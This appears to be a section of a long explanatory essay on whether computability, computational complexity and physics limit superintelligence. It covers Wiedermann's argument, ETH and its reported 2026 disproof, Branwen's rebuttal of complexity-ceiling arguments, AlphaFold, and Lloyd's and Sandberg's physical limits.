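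Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagrees, because intelligence may depend on how a machine works as well as on its answers. People would be less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question, even if the answers were just as good. A superintelligence would have to beat people at tasks such as chess with one minute on the clock, so speed must be part of the definition. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a definition that includes speed, so it remains an open question whether an algorithm could decide if a machine is superintelligent.

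Fox's correction is right, but it does not show that a general test exists. Some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable too. Anyone can check whether a Turing machine has exactly *n* states by counting them, but Fox proves that no method can tell, for every *n* and every machine, whether the machine has *n* states and also stops on every input. More practically, Fox points out that engineers don't face an arbitrary machine, because they can choose a design whose behaviour is easier to prove things about.

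### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

In 2012 the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory to argue that machines could not reach superintelligence. He started from the premise that minds keep changing as they interact with the world, so he modelled them as systems that can receive new information that no fixed program generates.

Information of this kind can settle many cases of the halting problem with a single number. Suppose someone has 1,000 programs and learns from a reliable source that exactly 620 of them eventually stop. They can run all the programs side by side until 620 have stopped, and they then know that the other 380 never will.

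Wiedermann concluded that human-level intelligence lies within a class of problems called Σ₂, and counted anything beyond the human level as superintelligence. A typical Σ₂ question is whether any input makes a given program run forever. Even a perfect halting checker could not answer all such questions, since it might have to test infinitely many inputs. Some problems in the class grow in difficulty faster than any computable function. Exponential growth in computing power would therefore never solve them, and Wiedermann thought it would not lead to superintelligence either.

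The argument depends on what membership in Σ₂ implies about people. Σ₂ is only an upper bound, which even a pocket calculator falls within, so people may be far below it. Nobody has shown that people can solve even the halting problem in general, and human life has no obvious counterpart to the source that supplies the number 620. A machine could also receive any information that people receive from the world.

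Wiedermann's ranking also measures something different from what Good and Bostrom had in mind. A beginner and a chess champion can both play legal moves, and no theorem puts them in different classes, but the champion nearly always wins. A machine that did a century of excellent research in a day would be superintelligent by Good's definition, even if an ordinary Turing machine could solve every problem it solved. Wiedermann's argument may show that computing power alone cannot raise a machine above a certain class, but no one has shown that people are above that class.

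### Quantum computers and hypercomputation

Quantum computers could not solve the halting problem. They can do certain calculations much faster, but an ordinary computer can imitate them, at worst with an exponential slowdown. A Turing machine could therefore answer any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory. Measuring a quantum bit, or qubit, yields only one ordinary bit, and the rest of the information in its state is lost. This limit applies even though a qubit's state can be any point on a sphere, which is sometimes given as a reason to think it holds infinite information.

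Fox takes the limit to be a fact about physics, a view known as the physical Church-Turing thesis: no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Even encoding a question in entangled particles, dropping them into a black hole and reading the answer from its radiation would not help. The thesis is well supported but unproved, and Penrose has proposed that some undiscovered physics in the brain violates it. If he is right, engineers might be able to build the same physics into a machine, and people would then lose their advantage.

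*Hypercomputation* means computing what no Turing machine can. The best-known proposal uses an idealised rotating black hole, where general relativity allows a computer to run for an infinite time while a traveller elsewhere receives all its signals within a finite time. The traveller would start a program and wait for a signal that it had stopped. If none arrived by a certain moment, the traveller would know that the program never stops. But the computer would need unlimited memory and energy, and many physicists expect that small disturbances would destroy the region of space the scheme relies on.

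Even a working device of this sort could solve the halting problem only for ordinary programs, not for programs that use the device. The same four-step proof applies to those programs, with a checker that also uses the device. Turing studied machines with this kind of outside help in 1939, and each has a halting problem that it cannot solve.

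## Problems that take too long to solve

A faster computer gets no closer to solving the halting problem, but hardly anybody needs a general solution to it. A more ordinary problem is finding a courier's shortest round trip through 100 addresses. A short program could solve it by comparing every route, but there are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ routes, and no computer could compare them all before the Sun burns out. Some sceptics think problems like this limit what any intelligence could achieve, however much computing power it had. Their argument depends on computational complexity, the theory of how fast the computation needed grows as problems get bigger. AI models settled several of that theory's main questions in the autumn of 2026.

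### Easy to check, hard to solve

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Deciding whether a road network connects two towns is in P. So is deciding whether a number is prime. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how three computer scientists in Kanpur proved this in 2002 by finding a polynomial-time method.

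NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these addresses shorter than 500 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone given such a route can add up the distances. A "no" is harder to prove, since failing to find a short route does not show that there isn't one. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the reverse is true is the most famous open question in computer science. If it were true, every puzzle with an easily checked solution would also have an efficient method for finding it.

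Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a problem whose best answer was found 14 months before researchers proved it was the best. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was no more than a hundredth of one per cent longer than the shortest possible. They proved that his route was the shortest in May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years' work by one computer.

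An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT. Suppose a hospital manager is deciding which nurses work on Saturday, and each rule involves at most three of them, such as "Ana works, or Ben works, or Carla stays at home". The problem is to determine whether any rota obeys all the rules. With 60 nurses there are 2⁶⁰ possible rotas, about a billion billion.

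Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by translating one into another. Suppose a school has to fit 40 exams into three days so that no student sits two on the same day. Each exam gets three yes-or-no variables, one per day, and a rule such as "chemistry is on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday". Each pair of exams with a student in common gets three more rules, such as "chemistry isn't on Monday, or physics isn't on Monday". The result is a 3-SAT problem with 120 variables, so a program that solved 3-SAT quickly would also timetable exams quickly. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in this way. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore mean that P equals NP.

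### The argument for a ceiling

Ramez Naam, the sceptic about swarms of AI agents, has long made an argument of this sort. His example was chemistry, where computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s but simulating molecules was still hard, because the work grows so steeply with the size of the molecule. The writer Gwern Branwen reconstructs the general argument in order to reject it, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

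1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such problems take exponential time, so anyone can solve only small cases.
3. An agent with much more computing power can therefore solve only slightly larger cases.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, even if there are many such agents.

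If all five premises are true, a machine with vastly more computing power than people would achieve only a little more than they do.

Premise 3 rests on simple arithmetic. Trying every setting of *n* yes-or-no variables takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. A machine doing 10¹⁵ steps a second, roughly the speed of one H100 chip, can try every setting of 66 variables in a day. Ten billion is about 2³³, so a machine ten billion times faster could handle only 33 more variables in a day. The table compares this with other rates of growth, ignoring constant factors.

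| Number of steps | Largest problem in a day | Largest problem in a day, ten billion times faster |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 4.4 million | 9.5 billion |
| 2^√*n* | 4,386 | 9,889 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 171 | 257 |
| 1.618ⁿ | 95 | 143 |
| 2ⁿ | 66 | 99 |

The two middle growth rates belong to known methods for 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) briefly explains the 1.618ⁿ method, which dates from 1985. The 1.307ⁿ method, from 2019, uses random choices. On the same chip, switching from trying everything to the 2019 method adds 105 variables to the largest problem that can be solved in a given time, three times as many as making the chip ten billion times faster. Any given method limits the size of problem that can be solved, but switching to a better one can raise that limit much more than faster hardware can.

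Trying every way of loading the removal firm's 100 boxes into its two lorries would take 20,000 years on the fast computer imagined earlier. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published a faster method. It splits the boxes into two groups of 50, lists the 2⁵⁰ possible loads from each group, sorts the lists and finds the pair of loads, one from each list, whose combined weight is closest to half the total. Each list takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, so the chip could finish in a few minutes if it had room for the lists. With 200 boxes, though, the same method would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take the chip 40 million years.

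### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved premise 2, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Until recently most theorists believed something even stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that, for some number *c* greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. If they were right, people might keep lowering the base of the exponential, as they have from 2 to 1.618 to 1.307, but it would always stay above some fixed number greater than 1.

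On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a disproof found by one of their models, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Both models had found their proofs on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

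2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *C* is a constant. In the 1.307ⁿ method the exponent is always about 0.39 times *n*. In the new method the multiplier keeps shrinking as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any floor.

The multiplier shrinks very slowly. If *C* were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, it would be 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31 for 2¹⁰²⁴. The method would overtake the 2019 one only for problems with more than 2⁵⁰⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

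The true constant is much larger. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's method, after improvements, beats the best older ones only above roughly 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. The figure for the original version was 2^(2.2 trillion). OpenAI's main method simply tries every setting when there are fewer than 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

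Anthropic's method puts the rules into many groups and gives each group a table of the variable settings it allows. Counting the solutions then means adding up an enormous number of products of table entries, because groups that share a variable must give it the same value. The method rewrites this calculation as simpler ones to be added or subtracted, each of which it can do in a convenient order. It then merges groups and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the exponent by about 0.7 but squares the number of groups required. Ten rounds would make the exponent 32 times smaller and need 2¹⁰²⁴ groups. Majdoddin also proves, using a simplified count of the computation required, that no method built on the same plan can help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Careful engineering therefore won't make this approach practical, though a different idea might.

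### Which problems gain from the disproof

The speed-up also applies to any problem that translates into 3-SAT without many more variables. The exam timetable is one, since it needs only three variables per exam. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists others, such as finding the largest group of people at a party who are all strangers to each other.

Fortnow points out that the new method does not speed up two of the best-known NP-hard problems. Subset Sum, which resembles loading the lorries, asks whether some of a list of *n* numbers add up to a given total, and still takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. The Travelling Salesman problem, the courier's problem, still takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. A translation has to record each city's place in the tour, which takes about log₂ *n* variables per city. A tour of 1,024 cities therefore needs 10,240 variables,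 and the method's savings are too small to make up for the extra ones. Problems whose solutions have to be connected, such as choosing relay stations that can all reach one another, have the same difficulty.

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH. Most of their conclusions need little change. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that no method for 3-SAT has an exponent as small as *n* to any fixed power below 1, such as *n*^0.99. For a million variables, *n*^0.99 is about 871,000, so the problem would be almost as hopeless as before. The new methods are consistent with the hypothesis, because √(log *n*) grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

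Some conclusions drawn from ETH did turn out to be wrong. Suppose you have a list of who is friends with whom, and want to know whether adding or removing at most *k* friendships would divide people into separate groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that this problem has a method whose running time is less than exponential in *k*. Other researchers then showed that no such method exists if ETH is true. Disproving ETH reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gave such a method the following month.

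### Other limits that AI models settled in 2026

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on it since about 2009, explains it in an abstract posted in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026). The conjecture can be stated in terms of clocks whose faces have *p* hours and rules for how far ahead one clock should be of another. If the clocks can obey all the rules at once, finding a setting that does so is easy, because setting one clock determines every clock linked to it. But if they can obey only 99 per cent of the rules, finding a setting that obeys even 1 per cent is NP-hard, provided that *p* is large enough.

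The unique games conjecture, if true, limits how far approximation can get round NP-hardness. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams that separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. The method may well do much better than its guarantee for a particular class.

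Computing the permanent of a square grid of numbers has been proved hard without any assumption about P and NP. The permanent of a two-by-two grid is *ad* + *bc*, and its determinant is *ad* − *bc*. For a 13-by-13 grid both are sums of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a statement theorists write as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of the conjecture, both with Lean versions. They show that as the grid grows, the number of steps needed to compute the permanent by adding and multiplying eventually exceeds every fixed power of the grid's size.

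This does not settle whether P equals NP, because a program can do more with numbers than add and multiply them, and deciding whether a short tour exists does not require calculating a formula that describes every tour.

Quantum computers could search faster, but the best-known quantum search method, which Lov Grover published in 1996, still takes exponential time, needing about 2^(*n*/2) steps to search 2ⁿ possibilities. A quantum computer as fast as the chip in the table could therefore handle about 132 variables in a day instead of 66. Much larger speed-ups exist for problems with a special pattern, such as factoring large numbers. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential speed-ups always need such structure, at least when speed is measured by how often the computer looks at its input. The company Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in November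 2026 with an unreleased Anthropic model, which took three days to find its first proof, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026).

Other results from the same weeks are faster methods, including one for linear programming. Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as how much of each paint a factory should mix, to make the most profit within limits on materials and labour. Polynomial-time methods for it have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they took depended on how many digits the figures had. On 24 November OpenAI published a *strongly* polynomial method, in which the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls finding such a method one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

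OpenAI also found the exact exponent for multiplying grids of numbers, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's time. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* grids. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the best possible exponent is 2.25. For 10,000-by-10,000 grids, that would mean a billion steps instead of a trillion if the constant factor were 1, which is unlikely.

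Even ignoring the constant factor, a theoretical breakthrough may have no practical value because it barely lowers the exponent. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, using an idea from an Anthropic model, overturned the conjecture that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. Their method takes *n*^1.9992 steps, which is about one per cent fewer for a list of a million numbers.

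### Whether anyone will settle P versus NP

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same, though most theorists suspect that they differ. Michael Sipser, who spent years on the problem, told Quanta Magazine that there was "no road map" to a proof (*Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge*, 2023).

When OpenAI released its hundreds of results in early October, Aaronson took solace that P versus NP was not among them, since the greatest problems in the field were apparently still very hard. But on 25 November, after the VP versus VNP proofs, he wrote that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. One reason for optimism is that several of the new results share a mathematical framework, the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions), which may have further uses.

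Fortnow expects no proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". He gave his reasons in June in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), and repeated the prediction in December. A proof has to rule out every polynomial-time method, including bizarre ones that don't search for a solution. Fortnow's colleague Bill Gasarch made up a method that looks for large groups of mutual friends by comparing certain numbers calculated from the whole network, at positions given by prime numbers. It doesn't work, but a proof must exclude every method of this kind, and theorists' only general way of dealing with arbitrary programs is to simulate them.

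One commenter objected that the proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many programs, and takes only a few lines. That proof works by running a program and doing the opposite. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that arguments of this type cannot settle P versus NP on their own, so the objection doesn't refute Fortnow's point. Another part of his case is now weaker. In June he stressed the huge gap between the problems AI had solved and the seven Clay Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI has since helped to solve two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

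### Proved limits and conjectured ones

As of December 2026, the limits cited in arguments from computational complexity range from theorems to refuted conjectures, but people often speak as if they were all equally well established.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Perfect play in chess takes exponential time as the board grows | Proved in 1981 |
| Computing the permanent by adding and multiplying takes more than polynomial time | Proved in November 2026 |
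| Guaranteeing more than 87.8 per cent when separating rivals takes more than polynomial time | Proved on the assumption that P ≠ NP |
| 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time | Open, and equivalent to P ≠ NP |
| The exponent for 3-SAT cannot be as small as *n*^0.99 | Open (follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis) |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* above zero | Disproved in October 2026 |

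The main evidence for ETH was that clever people had looked for a much faster method for decades and failed. Their failure is reasonable evidence about what people can find, but weaker evidence about what exists. Ryan Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis, and told AFP, in an interview The Standard republished, that he felt vindicated. Experts were also wrong in the other direction, since many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture.

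When people say a superintelligence could not do something because it takes exponential time, they usually mean that the best *known* method takes exponential time. A superintelligence would presumably find better methods, so part of the supposed limit on its ability comes from gaps in human knowledge.

However, none of the disproofs has so far made a practical problem easier, and the confirmed conjectures show that many of the limits are where theorists thought they were. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for most people, but he notes that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough and that extensions might eventually require stronger encryption.

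### Why a hard problem need not stop a machine

Branwen's replies to the argument for a ceiling would work even if premise 2 were true. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the cases people meet are often much easier. Branwen cites a satellite planning problem that was translated into a satisfiability problem with about 20 million variables and 70 million rules. A program solved it in 14.5 seconds. In the worst case, the best method in the table would take a day to solve a problem with 171 variables.

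Approximation helps too. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that they knew was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. The Unique Games result limits what a method can guarantee on every input, but a method could still give excellent answers on most inputs.

The argument also ignores constant factors. A person who checks one setting a second needs 17 minutes to try all the settings of ten variables. A chip that checks 10¹⁵ a second can do the same for 60 variables in about 19 minutes. Both face the same exponential growth, but the chip handles six times as many variables, which seems like more than "slightly" better. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, makes the related point that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to take over the world, because they would "merely need to be smarter than us".

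Sometimes the best response to a hard problem is to replace it with an easier one. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor. Codebreaking is a better example, because cipher designers aim for problems that are hard in nearly every case. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine ten billion times faster than our chip would still need some 10⁵² seconds to try them all. But Branwen lists ways in which America's National Security Agency gets round encryption without solving the mathematics, such as intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. So even if the cipher has no flaw, and the limit on guessing its key is as firm as any in this field, the message may not be safe.

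Small advantages can also compound, contrary to premises 4 and 5. Cutting costs by one or two per cent greatly increases a delivery company's profit if its margin is only a few per cent. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied that it would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. However, the value of a small advantage depends on the situation. Being slightly better may win nearly everything in a race or a market, but a slightly better bridge design brings only a slight improvement.

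Naam applied a version of the argument to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Branwen answers that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. This is a good answer to Naam's example, but it does not show that improvement would continue. Steeply rising difficulty could still slow improvement down, and Branwen claims only that it might not stop until far above the human level.

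Branwen's case seems right overall. It defeats the general argument, which works only if every premise holds for most useful tasks. It doesn't show which tasks will be easy in practice, and Branwen accepts that finding out would take a much more detailed analysis of each.

### Protein folding as a test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. If each link could take three positions, a chain of 100 would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1998 theorists proved that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models that place the amino acids on a grid. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that could be exponentially hard, and in October 2021 MIT Technology Review still listed it among the problems that a proof of P = NP would make more tractable.

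By then an AI system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, had already made most of the difficulty irrelevant. In a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes the entrants had not seen, its typical error was about the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Three of Branwen's replies explain this success. AlphaFold had to deal with typical cases, because natural proteins are not arbitrary chains. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold quickly and reliably, usually in less than a few seconds, so their shapes are much easier to find than the worst case suggests. An approximate answer was also good enough, since biologists can do a lot with a shape that is off by the width of an atom.

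Most importantly, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from existing data instead of searching through shapes for the one with the lowest energy. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compares related proteins in different species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein.

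Constant-factor gains in speed mattered less, since a chip doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would still need more than 10²⁴ years to go through 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. AlphaFold also relied on half a century of laboratory measurements, and its predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, proteins with no fixed shape and the effects of single mutations. Branwen's replies depend on such data being available. Where nobody has collected them, changing the problem as AlphaFold did may not be possible.

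### A proof that machines cannot learn to be like people

Another complexity argument concerns how anyone could build a human-like machine. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove that producing human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. They generously assume that an engineer can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and has a perfect source of examples of what people do in each situation. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, whose behaviour is acceptable noticeably more often than chance.

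The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be as hard as anything in NP. The input is a set of examples, each labelled yes or no. Either a short program labels all of them correctly, or no program, even one a good deal longer, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which case it is.

An engineer with the supposed learning method could easily find out whether a short program exists by running the method on some of the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If that program did better than a coin flip, a short program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. The learning method therefore cannot run in polynomial time unless programs that use random choices can solve NP problems in polynomial time. The result depends on a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP, as van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge.

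A 2024 reply by Michael Guerzhoy identifies a more serious gap. The proof shows that no method can learn from *every* possible source of examples for which a short program exists, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. Every step of the proof would apply unchanged to telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, which phones can already do. Legg's theorem about predictors likewise concerns only programs that must learn every sequence.

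Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the built-in leanings of real learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. Both are difficult. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn either, so the theorem doesn't settle whether machines can learn it. The progress of language models since 2024 is evidence that a great deal of human behaviour can be learned from examples, though not that all of it can. Children learn language from far fewer words than any language model reads, helped by a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Because the theorem is about arbitrary data, it cannot show that engineers will fail to find a substitute for what evolution provided.

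## What physics allows

Every computer is a physical object, so some limits on it would remain even if it ran the best possible program. Physicists have formulas for the most computing that a given amount of energy, matter and space can do. These limits are far above what brains or today's chips achieve, so they are more useful for showing how far a machine could surpass us than for identifying what would stop a superintelligence.

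### The energy it takes to erase a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer must give off heat whenever it throws information away. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 regardless. Two different starting points now lead to the same result. The laws that govern particles never merge two situations into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere outside the cell. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

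*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, puts this at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre. In deep space, at 3 kelvin, the minimum is a hundred times lower.

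A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the minimum energy physics allows. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computation is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that power would be enough for about seven million erasures per operation. Even if each operation had to erase a hundred bits, the brain would be using 70,000 times the minimum energy, or 700 times if its computation is at the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of the power goes to sending signals and keeping cells alive. A better design could therefore do far more thinking on 20 watts, unless brains compute much more than these estimates suggest.

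### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that a measurement could tell apart from it. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this takes a time of at least πħ/2*E*, where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The number of steps per second can therefore be no more than

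2*E*/πħ

which is about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states manages only half that rate.

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had derived a similar limit from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the 1960s, though his argument was less secure. Bremermann's limit is *mc*²/*h*, where *m* is the computer's mass, *c* is the speed of light and *h* is 2πħ. It is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin figure.

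Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total number of steps per second. If a thousand processors share it equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed. A designer can choose between a few fast processors and many slow ones.

### How much information fits in a space

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein worked out in 1981 how much information a region can hold, given its radius *R* and the energy *E* inside it. The Bekenstein bound is

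*I* ≤ 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

bits. If all the energy is in the form of mass, this equals 2.6 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. Sandberg calculates that a hydrogen atom could hold at most about four million bits and a proton 44. One kilogram in a one-litre ball could hold no more than 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Storing more information in the same space takes more energy, and energy produces gravity. Past a certain point, the region collapses into a black hole. A black hole exactly reaches the Bekenstein bound, the limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, while ordinary matter stays far below it.

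### One kilogram in one litre

The physicist Seth Lloyd made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He considered what a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could do if only the laws of physics limited it. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, for which the Margolus-Levitin formula gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

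Lloyd calculated the memory by counting the possible states of the energy inside a litre. The answer was about 2 × 10³¹ bits, assuming all the matter had turned into radiation at about 590 million kelvin. Lloyd compares the working machine to a thermonuclear explosion.

This "ultimate laptop" would do as much in a second as 5 × 10³⁵ H100 chips, but it would still be too slow for some of the problems from the last section. In a day, an H100 could try every setting of 66 yes-or-no variables, and Lloyd's machine could do the same for 184. Lloyd's machine would need about 500 million times the age of the universe to try every possible 256-bit key. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd later applied the same formula to everything we can observe, which gives the 10¹²⁰ operations that Özkural took as the universe's total so far.

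No one is likely to build the ultimate laptop, partly because of heat. Any real machine makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit, which releases heat. Lloyd calculated that the laptop could tolerate fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's total output, through the surface of a one-litre volume.

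Lloyd also considered ordinary solid matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and each could change state about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would be a problem, because reading just 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

### Bigger machines and slower signals

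A larger computer can hold more, but signals take longer to travel between its parts. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and no signal can travel faster. In the time a signal takes to cross Lloyd's laptop, each of its bits could flip about ten billion times. Its parts would therefore have to do nearly all their work without exchanging signals.

Compressing a computer shortens the time signals take to cross it but reduces its memory. Lloyd's extreme case is a one-kilogram black hole, about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius. It could do as many operations per second as an uncompressed computer of the same mass but hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes, far less than a modern data centre. A signal could travel around it in about the time one bit takes to flip. No one knows whether a black hole could be programmed, and this one would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

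Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one step takes. For the human brain this ratio is about 1, since a fast nerve signal crosses ten centimetres in a thousandth of a second and a neuron takes about as long to fire. The brain as a whole reacts in tenths of a second. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be that wide before delays began to slow it down. A mind running 10,000 times faster, as in the earlier thought experiment, could be only three kilometres wide, and one running at a million times human speed only 30 metres.

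Sandberg sketched designs for very large computers to see how they might work. "Zeus" is a diamond-like ball 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much bigger, because at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres its own gravity would start to break the chemical bonds at its centre. Most of Zeus would be wiring, running through the interior to connect processors in a surface layer only 1,350 metres thick. "Uranos" is a swarm of machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would collect the star's light for power.

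| Machine | Stored bits | Operations per second | Signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 10¹⁵ | a thousandth of a second |
| Kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | less than a billionth of a second |
| Kilogram of radiation (Lloyd) | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | less than a billionth of a second |
| Zeus (Sandberg) | up to 10⁴⁷ | up to 10⁴⁹ | 0.06 seconds |
| Uranos (Sandberg) | up to 10⁵² | 10⁵¹ | 11 minutes on average |

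Zeus is slower than Lloyd's single kilogram because Sandberg built it from parts that engineers might plausibly make, which switch in a trillionth of a second. Each processor could still take 60 billion steps while waiting for a message from the far side. Because of this delay, Zeus could be a single mind at human speed, but at 10,000 times that speed it would be more like a society. Messages in Uranos would take 11 minutes to arrive, so it could hardly be one mind in any ordinary sense.

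Sandberg thinks larger minds might stay unified as people do. The lower levels of the brain handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower levels step in when needed, yet we experience the whole as one. A planet-sized mind could have more such levels. This is a conjecture, and whether such minds stay unified may not matter much, since a well-organised society of machines would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's collective definition.

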